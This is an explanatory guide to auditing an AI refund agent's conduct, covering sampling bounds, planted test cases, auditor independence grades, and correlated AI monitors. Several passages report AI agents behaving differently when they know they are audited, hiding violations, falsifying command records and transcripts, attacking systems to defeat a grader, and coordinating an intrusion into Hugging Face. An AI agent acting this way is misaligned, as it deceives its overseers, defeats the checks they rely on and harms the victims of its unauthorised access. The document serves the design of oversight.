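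halo-record keeps hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original values. Its redaction looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, so a customer's description of an illness could slip through. A plain hash also protects only values that are hard to guess. Anyone with the retailer's customer list can hash every address on it and look for matches, and a refund of up to $200 has only 20,000 possible amounts. A hash that uses a secret key avoids this, provided that the key is not stored with the log.

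The retailer also has to keep the records long enough to use them. If the mail gateway deletes each log entry after 30 days, a reviewer on day 90 has no independent record of the emails from the first 60 days.

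## Sample the agent's work and say what a clean sample shows

Once the reviewer has reconciled the payment processor's ledger with the agent's log, software can compare all 12,000 refunds with the records of returns, lost parcels and approvals. But a person has to read the file to find out whether a returned parcel was an empty box, or whether the agent misdescribed the case to the employee who approved it. At ten minutes a file, reading all 12,000 would take 2,000 hours and reading 300 would take 50, so most retailers would read a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

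### Drawing the sample

The reviewer should draw the sample from the processor's ledger, not from the agent's log, which may omit refunds. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should pick the refunds at random after they have been paid. The team can supply documents for those refunds, but it can't replace an awkward case with another. If a file lacks the record needed to tell whether the refund was a violation, the reviewer counts the refund as a possible violation and doesn't draw a replacement.

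The reviewer also has to choose what to count, such as single actions, whole tasks or sessions of work. The choice should match the renewal claim. The retailer samples payouts because its claim is about payouts. But some breaches, such as two $175 refunds on a $200 purchase, are visible only across a whole order. For each sampled payout, the reviewer should therefore look at every other payout on the same order.

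A rate per action can also look better just because the agent takes more actions. Suppose an agent commits one violation in 2% of its tasks. If each task takes 5 actions, 0.4% of its actions are violations. If each takes 20, the rate is 0.1%, although the same number of customers are affected. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a paper on random audits of AI agents, suggests multiplying the rate per action by the average number of actions per task, which gives 2% in both cases. The result is an upper limit on the share of tasks affected, because it is too high when some tasks contain several violations.

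### What 300 clean reviews show

Suppose the reviewer reads 300 refunds and finds no violations. Let p be the share of all refunds that were improper. Each draw has a 1 − p chance of being proper, so the chance that n independent draws are all proper is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 clean reviews, the bound is 0.99%, or about 119 of the 12,000 refunds. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the reviewer would need 2,995 clean reviews. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews gives nearly the same bounds.

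The formula slightly overstates the bound because it assumes the same refund can be drawn twice, which doesn't happen in a real sample. The exact bound is 117 improper refunds after 300 clean reviews, and 10, rather than the formula's 12, after 2,995.

The 95% means that if the retailer used this method on many agents, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the retailer knew about the agent beforehand. The bound also covers only the past 90 days, so it is weak evidence about the next 90 if developers change the model.

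If the retailer had decided in advance to tolerate improper refunds in up to 0.5% of cases, it would need 598 clean cases to support renewal, not 300. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of that limit, has only a 55% chance of passing this test. The retailer could instead plan to review 947 cases and accept one improper refund, which gives the same 95% confidence and raises this agent's chance of passing to 76%. It has to choose between these plans before it sees any results.

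When the sample contains violations, the same reasoning gives a higher bound. One violation in 300 raises it from 1.0% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Two unresolved files have the same effect as two violations.

### Reviewers who miss violations

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they catch only a share c of them, each draw exposes a violation with probability c × p, so reviewers must divide the bound by c. If they catch half, the bound after 300 clean reviews is about 2%, or 200 violations in 10,000 actions. The table shows the bound for other samples with no violations found.

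| Clean reviews | Reviewers catch every violation | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20% |

To estimate the catch rate, the retailer can plant known violations. It copies 50 refund files, changes each copy so that the refund breaks the policy, and mixes the copies into the reviewers' queue without telling the reviewers which files are planted. It removes the planted files before it counts violations. If the reviewers find 40 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%. With only 50 planted cases, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 67% to 89%. Dividing the 1.0% bound by the lower end, to be cautious, raises it to 1.5%. Either the original bound or the catch-rate interval could be wrong, so the combined result has a confidence of about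 92.5% instead of 95%.

If the planted cases are easier to spot than real violations, the measured catch rate will be too high. A $900 refund under a $200 limit, for example, would be too obvious to be useful. The retailer could base the cases on violations found in earlier reviews, but those are only the ones that somebody noticed, so it should also include some that a colleague has tried to disguise.

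Reviewers may also pay more attention during the test. With 50 planted files among 300 real ones, at least one file in seven contains a violation, while a real queue might have one in a thousand. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that keeping people vigilant costs more as an AI system's errors become rarer. Spreading the planted files over reviews of several agents would help, because each queue would have only a few. The planted files also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

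A language model used as the reviewer still needs this test. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse records of the attack on Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the analysis at roughly $400,000 in API credits. The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so people could hardly have read them all. A model may do better with refund files, which are much shorter, but the retailer should measure this with planted files, as it would for a human reviewer.

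A second reviewer helps if the two miss different things. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of several independent checks detects a false claim as 1 minus the product of their miss rates. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% would together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. But two copies of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes. If both miss the same 10 of the 50 planted files, the catch rate is still 80%.

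### Clustered, rare and severe violations

Violations often come in clusters, for example after a bad software update. Suppose the agent worked in 400 sessions of 30 refunds each, and the reviewer picks 10 sessions at random and reads every refund in them. The reviewer has read 300 refunds, but if the agent's faults affect whole sessions, the effective sample size is 10. The bound on the share of bad sessions is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

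Most clustering is less extreme. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how alike cases in the same cluster are, from 0 to 1. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 refunds give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound is 3.8%. Drawing 300 refunds separately from the whole ledger makes the 1% bound valid again, however clustered the violations are.

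Even then, the sample can miss a short burst of improper refunds. If the agent issued 60 in one night and no others that quarter, 0.5% of the quarter's refunds would be improper, and a random sample of 300 would miss all 60 about 22% of the time. The reviewer should therefore draw some refunds from every week and separately look into days with unusual totals.

Rare violations are even harder to find by sampling. If the reviewer reads a share f of the refunds, the chance of drawing at least one of k violations is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For a single violation, this is f. A sample of 300 from 12,000 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires reading 95% of the refunds. If one violation would change the renewal decision, the retailer should review every action where that kind of violation could occur.

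Stratification, which means dividing the actions into groups and sampling each at its own rate, makes this practical. Refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with are an obvious way to commit fraud. Suppose the retailer's agent issued 200 of these, and the retailer has time to review 500 actions. The table shows what the retailer would learn if reviewers found no violations, assuming they miss none.

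| Plan | Possible violations among the 200 | Possible violations overall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 refunds at random from all 12,000 | About 8 of them reviewed, which allows a rate of 31% | 72 |
| All 200, plus 300 at random from the other 11,800 | None | 117 |

Stratification gives a weaker bound on the total number of violations but certainty about the group where each violation does the most harm. That seems worthwhile when most of the other refunds are for $20. But if reviewers miss 20% of violations, reading every file in that group still leaves some undetected, so two people should read each of the 200 files.

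The reviewer also has to weight the groups when estimating total violations. If there are 3 violations among the 200 and 2 in the sample of 300, the best estimate is 3 + 2 × 11,800/300, or about 82. Pooling them as 5 violations in 500 would give 120.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits of cases that cross some monitoring threshold, such as a third refund to the same customer. Auditing flagged cases finds violations faster, but the reviewer should keep those cases out of the random sample because they are likely to be worse than average. Flagged cases can also take a lot of time to review. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 refunds are improper, and an automated monitor flags 90% of improper refunds and 5% of proper ones. Staff would have to read about 610 files to find 11 violations. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026)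 argue in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that when regulators have limited time to check what an AI monitor flags, its false alarms matter as much as its ability to detect violations.

### Looking at the results more than once

Few retailers would wait until day 90 to look at the results. If they look each week, they may stop as soon as the numbers are good enough, which would make the usual 95% bound unreliable.

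For example, a reviewer who wants to show that fewer than 1% of refunds were improper could do so by finding no improper refunds in a sample of 300, at most 1 in 475, or at most 2 in 630. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the agent has a slightly less than 5% chance of passing any one of these tests by luck. But if the reviewer starts with 300 refunds, extends the sample to 475 after a failure, and then to 630 after a second failure, the agent's chance of passing by luck rises to 9.2%, and further extensions would raise it again.

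The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% risk of error among them. With 13 weekly looks, each has a risk of 0.05/13 = 0.38%, and 300 clean reviews give a bound of 1.8% instead of 1.0%. If the retailer doesn't want to fix the number, it can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with a less than 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. The reviewer can then stop at any time, but the bound is somewhat wider at any given sample size. Zhu and colleagues use a confidence sequence for their audits.

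### When conduct depends on the audit

All these bounds hold only if the agent treats a refund the same way whether or not a reviewer will read it. If it behaves well only in the cases the reviewer draws, a clean sample provides no evidence about how it handles the others.

Zhu and colleagues show that, to rule out an agent behaving differently when audited, an auditor must ensure that nothing the agent can observe before it commits to an action depends on whether that case was selected for audit. They prove that an estimate from random audits is unbiased for every possible agent only if this condition holds. The condition matters even if the agent has no bad motives, because an outsider could plant an instruction that makes it do this.

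If the condition fails, the size of the error depends on two numbers. Let ε be the share of cases audited, and let D measure how well the agent can tell audited cases from others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The audit can then understate the violation rate by up to

(1 − ε) × D.

With 20% of cases audited and D = 1, that is 80 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial example in which the agent was told which of 500 cases the auditor had drawn. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of all cases, but the audit's estimate was 0.0%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.1%.

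They then showed a real model, gpt-4.1-mini, which cases had been drawn for audit and planted an instruction to hold back in those cases. The model attempted violations in 14.6% of audited cases and 22.1% of the others. An audit of 20% of cases would therefore estimate the rate of attempts at 14.6% when the overall rate was 20.6%. In 400 resampled runs of 4,000 cases each, the audit's upper bound reached the 22.1% rate for unaudited cases less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% when the agent couldn't see the draw.

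Auditing more cases doesn't solve the problem unless the retailer audits nearly all of them. With D = 1, it would have to audit 95% to keep the possible error below 5 points. A moderate increase can make the result more misleading, because it narrows the range around the wrong estimate faster than it corrects the estimate. In the tests with gpt-4.1-mini, the upper bound became unreliable after about 4,900 cases at a 5% audit rate, but after only 1,600 at 20%.

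It isn't clear how often agents would do this unprompted. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in gpt-4.1-mini when no instruction named the sign of an audit. That model is old and small by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might behave differently, but this study doesn't show that one does.

A retailer that draws its sample of refunds from the ledger after the processor has paid them meets the condition for those refunds, because the agent can't go back and change its decision. But by then the money has gone. Where the retailer needs to check an action before it happens, it is safest to check every action of that kind. Then ε = 1, so there is no draw for the agent to detect and the possible bias is zero.

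Drawing the sample late doesn't help if the agent has hidden the violation so well that the reviewer can't see it in the file. Zhu and colleagues leave this case out. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) compares it to data missing not at random, where whether a value is recorded depends on the value itself. Planted files don't fully solve this, because they measure how well reviewers spot violations the retailer planted, not ones the agent hid.

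### When rare audits deter violations

Besides measuring an agent's conduct, audits might improve it if the prospect of being audited makes violations less attractive. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines this with an economic model. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its results are mathematical predictions, not measurements of real agents.

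In the model, a provider writes the agent's objective, including any penalties, and chooses when to audit. The agent understands the audits and the scoring. It can do the task in an authorised way, or commit a violation and put effort into hiding it, including by altering records. There are different types of agent, so an audit policy may deter some but not others.

In the standard economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a person is deterred when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large enough penalty can make up for rare inspections. This has limits with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth and many would refuse a job on such terms. Gans and Holden argue that these limits don't apply to a penalty in an AI agent's objective, which the provider can make much larger than the reward the agent would lose. Rare audits can then deter every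 type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn before it acts whether it will be audited.

A simplified inequality shows how these parts fit together. It is an illustration, not the paper's own formula. An audit deters a violation if

audit chance × chance that evidence survives × penalty > gain.

Suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation and the auditor checks 5% of cases. To deter the violation, the penalty must exceed about 1 / (0.05 × 0.9) = 22 if the evidence survives 90% of the time, and 200 if it survives only 10% of the time. Raising the survival rate from 10% to 90% deters violations as much as raising the audit rate from 5% to 45%, and is probably much cheaper for a retailer that already has the payment processor's ledger.

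The inequality overstates the effect of large penalties because it treats the chance that evidence survives as fixed. A larger penalty gives the agent more reason to hide a violation. If a penalty of 30 leads the agent to hide violations so well that evidence survives only 10% of the time, 30 is no longer enough. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

For the same reason, more auditing can lead to more concealment. Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing deters some violations but leaves the rest better hidden. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent commits 100 violations a quarter, evidence survives for 90 of them, and the retailer audits 10% of cases, so it finds 9. When the retailer doubles the audit rate, violations fall to 60, but evidence survives for only 15, so it finds 3. Findings have fallen by two-thirds, but violations have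 fallen by only 40%. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a drop in findings after a stricter audit reflects an equal drop in violations.

Gans and Holden see this pattern in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's evaluation asked agents to exploit particular weaknesses and submit secret strings as proof. Many agents had already obtained the strings by unauthorised means, but the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended weakness. They went on attacking other systems to find a way to defeat the check, which OpenAI's grader never made. Some agents also developed ways to make their command records show actions they hadn't taken. According to MINT Research, at least 96 transcripts contained successful fakes. Expecting an audit did change the agents' behaviour, but largely by leading them to try to evade it.

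### What a penalty means for a model

An AI agent has no wealth to lose, so it isn't obvious what would count as a penalty. Gans and Holden make the penalty part of the training objective. When an audit exposes a violation during training, the model's reward falls, which makes similar behaviour less likely later. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) applies the same idea to failing to report. In an unsafe situation, an agent that could have reported the task but stayed silent is penalised if the auditor happens to check that agent, even if another agent stopped the task.

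The retailer usually can't impose this kind of penalty, because it bought the model from a company that had already trained it, but it can restrict the agent. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models an operator that reviews tasks in blocks and, when it sees a bad sign, may confine the agent to a sandbox, have it retrained or revoke its permissions. In the paper's example, each improper task has a 40% chance of showing such a sign. A block of three improper tasks has a 78% chance of showing at least one, but a longer block also delays the restriction. If each task of delay takes 10% off the weight of the loss from restriction, a block of one deters gains of up to 36% of that loss, a block of three 57% and a block of five 54%. By this reasoning, an operator shouldn't leave every consequence until day 90.

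All this assumes that the prospect of a restriction affects what the agent does. A model not trained on the consequences of losing its permissions may not respond to them at all. Revoking the permission still protects the retailer's money, since an agent without access can't issue refunds, but the retailer shouldn't count on the threat of revocation to improve the agent's behavior beforehand.

Penalties in training have limits too. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* points out that trainers can raise the penalty for violations they notice, but can't set one for stakes that never come up in training. A model that learned to resist a small gain might not resist a much larger one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to AI models, cites research showing that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That is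 evidence against relying on rare audits with huge penalties for people, but whether the same is true for models is an open question.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* starts from the opposite assumption, that the operator can't punish the AI at all. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), the operator instead runs tests that the AI can't tell from real work. A misaligned system then either reveals itself in a test or behaves well in real tasks, in case they are tests. This result is also theoretical, and it depends on the AI being unable to tell the difference.

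### Credit for stopping safely

The remaining way to deter violations is to reduce what the agent gains from them. Gans and Holden consider an agent that gets credit only for completing a task, when the task has no authorised solution. If the agent stops, it gets nothing. If it commits a violation and the audit catches it, it loses only the credit, which it wouldn't have got by stopping either. Unless there is a further penalty, it has an incentive to commit the violation.

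Giving an agent credit for stopping and reporting a problem lowers the penalty needed to deter violations. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 and stopping to report is worth 0.8, so a violation gains the agent only 0.2 instead of 1. With a 5% audit chance, the penalty needed falls from 22 to 4.4 if evidence survives 90% of the time, and from 200 to 40 if it survives 10% of the time. Gans and Holden recommend this credit for agents that can erase evidence because it works even when evidence is weak. They also recommend making concealment less worthwhile and removing ways to do it.

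The refund agent faces a task like this whenever a customer demands money back for goods they have kept. If developers tune the agent on the share of tickets it closes, they reward it for paying, because that is the quickest way to close the ticket. The retailer could count a correct refusal or a referral to staff as a success. It shouldn't give so much credit for referrals that the agent refers every difficult case, and it should include referrals in the random sample to check that they were necessary.

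## Choose an outside monitor or auditor and check its independence

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should draw the sample, read the refund files and investigate the payouts that don't match. Being outside the team is only one kind of independence, since the auditor may still work for the retailer or rely on an AI model from the company that built the agent's model.

### Four parties an auditor may depend on

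| Independent of | What would undermine it | What the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent can change the auditor's records, or text that it writes in a refund file can mislead an AI auditor | Whether the agent has any access to the auditor's systems, and whether planted files with misleading text fool the auditor |
| The team that runs it | The team chooses the cases, or its manager also manages the auditor | Who draws the sample, and who decides the auditor's pay and promotion |
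| The operator | The retailer can dismiss the auditor or suppress the findings | Who appoints the auditor, who pays, and who may publish |
| The model's developer | The auditor uses the developer's model, depends on its logs or earns money from it | Which model the auditor uses, and what other business the two companies do |

The retailer's internal audit department can be independent of the agent and its team, but not of the retailer. An outside accounting firm is further removed, although it may want the retailer to hire it again next year. If the firm's software runs on the same model as the refund agent, the firm also depends on the model's developer.

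A renewal doesn't always need all four. The retailer loses the money when its agent pays improper refunds, so it has good reason to want an honest answer, and internal auditors may be enough for its own decision. Independence from the retailer matters more when an insurer or a business customer will rely on the result.

### Grading an audit on three scales

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: principal, substrate and evidence. The principal is whoever controls the auditor. The substrate is the set of technical components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, safety filters and hosting. The evidence scale concerns who could have altered the records unnoticed.

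| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The auditor uses the same model version, tools, filters and hosting as the agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the agent can't change but the operator or provider can |
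| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud host | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat, on independently obtained data | Records from secure hardware that certifies which code produced them |

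The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one safeguard, so a strong score elsewhere can't compensate for a weak one. Suppose the retailer's internal auditors use a second agent, built on the refund agent's model and tools, to check the provider's logs. The audit scores 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

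Two more rules are useful whether or not the retailer adopts the grades. If an auditor won't disclose what its AI is built on, its substrate grade can't exceed 1. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it.

The payment processor's ledger is hard to grade under this scheme. It seems to merit at least a 2, because the agent, the retailer and the model's provider cannot rewrite it. But the paper's grading procedure requires signatures and a witnessed log for a 2, and an ordinary ledger may lack them. The retailer should grade the ledger by who could have changed it.

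A record with a high evidence grade can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that tracks changes to web pages. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show what it covers, what it leaves out, and whether the observation finished.

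### What the grades predict, and the objections to them

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled how likely different audits are to find and report a fault that the agent missed. The model multiplies the chance that the auditor's AI catches the fault by the chance that the audit team reports it. If the fault leaves no trace in the available records, the result is zero. For the internal audit above, they assume the second agent would share 90% of the first one's misses, so it catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume the team reports 60% of what it learns, so the audit has a 5.9% chance (0.6 × 9.9%) of finding and reporting the fault.

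The table shows each audit's result for the type of fault it is worst at finding, out of four types. One of the four is an operator rewriting the log afterwards.

| Audit | Principal, substrate, evidence | Grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different model and fixed checks, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
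| Outside firm, different model and fixed checks, certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different model and fixed checks, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against using them as expected detection rates. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary its two assumptions. The model also excludes anything human auditors find themselves, although their own reading would be a large part of the work if they went through 300 refund files.

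The comparison is still a good reason to ask what an outside firm's software runs on before paying the firm. The two audits with grade 1 also have very different worst cases, so an auditor should report all three scores.

Taiko Toeda, who reran the calculations, raised two objections in a comment called *Declared Parameters, Ordinal Grades*. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite it as a draft from 5 October 2026 and accept both objections in a revised version of their paper.

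The first concerns the claim that adding similar auditors can't push the chance of a miss below a certain floor. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, and their misses are about as correlated as those measured in one panel of AI judges, the floor in the paper's model is 4.6%. Toeda objected that this is only the highest floor consistent with such data. Another model fits the same figures for one and two auditors but has no floor. In that model, the chance that all nine auditors miss a fault is 0.94%, compared with 4.64% in the paper's model. Telling the models apart would require tests with three or more auditors.

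Toeda also objects that the paper compared these panels with an ideal. Two fully independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss 1% of them. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent and an auditor from a different vendor would both miss 4.9%, and even with a substrate grade of 3 the figure is 1.4%. Using a different model would still help, but the retailer shouldn't expect a rate as low as 1%.

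The revised paper also says that a 2 on one scale may not be worth as much as a 2 on another. It suggests a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems, which makes the worst case 45.8%. The internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 fails that minimum but gets a higher result, 51.6%. The thresholds are therefore provisional, and the three questions behind the scores are more useful than the grade.

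### Why nine AI judges may give two opinions

A retailer could use several AI monitors from different companies instead of choosing one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much this adds. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

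The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and the number of independent votes that nine such judges are worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The same correction reduces the effective size of a clustered sample of refunds. With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391).

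The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

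Unanimity was also less reassuring than it looks. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Some of this agreement on "wrong" answers may occur because the sentences are ambiguous. Kohli found that disagreement among the human labellers explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. When models chose the better of two answers, the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes. But none of these tasks involved monitoring an agent, and errors might be less correlated in refund checks, which have clearer right answers.

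If AI monitors were equally correlated, a second one would still help, but by less than the usual calculation implies. For two monitors that each miss a share p, with correlation ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two monitors each miss 20% of violations (p = 0.2) and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.391, both miss the same violation 10.3% of the time. Together they catch about 90% of violations, compared with 96% if their misses were independent.

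The retailer can measure how often two monitors miss the same violations by using the planted files it already uses to test reviewers. Suppose each monitor misses 10 of 50 planted violations. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same violations, and together they would catch about 48. If both miss the same 8, they catch only 42 together, 2 more than either catches alone. A program that compares each refund with the warehouse's returns might add more than a third AI model would, since the program is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first two.

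### The METR and Redwood investigation

The attack on Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed outside investigation of AI agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the conditions under which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

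The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI added the last of the seven questions. The scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. A reviewer deciding whether such agents should keep their permissions would want answers to all three, so even a flawless report would leave much of that decision unresolved.

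METR and Redwood took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them say so. They reported that it had not. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others.

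They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each data set. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

#### Testing whether the records were complete

At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that these covered only a minority of what the agents had done, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. The investigators then asked for a set chosen by a simple, stated rule, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

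To test the coverage of this larger set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93. For another six, they found the agent but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or lost some activity. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure is about 86% to 97%.

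This test works because the message board and the transcripts are separate records. It can't reveal agents that never posted on the board, and the investigators found some communication elsewhere, though they believe it was a small share. OpenAI also supplied the board's contents, which it collected after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators think agents probably didn't change much there, but they couldn't rule it out.

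An auditor of the refund agent can copy the test by drawing 100 payouts from the processor's ledger and asking the agent's team for the transcript behind each. If the team can produce only 30, any conclusion about how the agent reasons rests on less than a third of its work, however detailed those transcripts are.

#### Falsified records and an analyst under suspicion

Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. Their automated search missed some falsification they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. More skilful falsification might also leave no sign in a transcript.

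The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit. A general search for deception had missed them, and the investigators found the first examples while following up on its results. They then searched specifically for tampering and found many more. If they had stopped after the two days OpenAI first offered, they would have treated these transcripts as more reliable than they were.

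The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made errors, was overconfident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' conduct look more defensible. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the investigation would get at most 2 for its principal, 0 or 1 for substrate and probably 1 for evidence, since OpenAI controlled the logs. Its overall grade would be 0 or 1, similar to a company's internal audit. Yet it produced detailed, unflattering findings that OpenAI had not chosen for it. A low grade is more a reason to doubt an all-clear than to dismiss evidence of misconduct. The retailer can directly check any violation an auditor finds, even if the auditor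 shares the agent's blind spots.

### What affected outsiders know

People and companies affected by an agent's actions keep records that neither the operator nor the developer controls, and they sometimes learn of a problem first. For example, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own agents.

Their records can also confirm or correct an investigation's findings. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts were consistent with this. OpenAI told the investigators that it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account. Hugging Face's account records would test that claim better than OpenAI's records, because a successful attempt would have created an account on Hugging Face.

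But affected parties can also find out late. Services Australia, the government agency that handles welfare payments, learned only in September about access that agents had gained in June. If reviewers had assessed the agents in August, the lack of complaints from the agency would not have helped them tell whether the access had happened. Routine log deletion can also destroy the victim's evidence before the victim is notified.

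For the refund agent, the outsiders are mainly customers. The auditor could write to a random sample of them and ask whether they received the refund in the ledger and what the agent told them. The sample should also include customers whose requests the agent refused, since they don't appear in a ledger of payouts. Replies should go straight to the auditor, because an agent that handles the retailer's inbox could otherwise answer or close them.

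Customers still waiting for a refund will probably say so, but those refunded for goods they kept have a reason to stay quiet. Customers' answers can therefore supplement the warehouse's records but not replace them.

### Access, money and embedded evaluators

Outsiders without access to a company can't do most of this work. Wijk and colleagues needed the transcripts, explanations from nine OpenAI researchers, and enough computing capacity to search through everything. Their understanding improved a great deal with each visit. After the first visit, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. The third visit let them reconstruct how the agents' joint projects developed.

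Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside a company for an extended period. The main argument for them is that they can do better than reviewers who get six days after an attack. They would know which logs exist before an incident, could ask for any they hadn't been given while the company still had them, and would be harder to mislead with a selection of convenient logs.

The argument for keeping evaluators at a distance is that depending on a company for access can influence their judgement, even when the company doesn't pay them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis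 and tone. Embedded evaluators would face the same pressure for longer, and might come to see the company's staff as colleagues.

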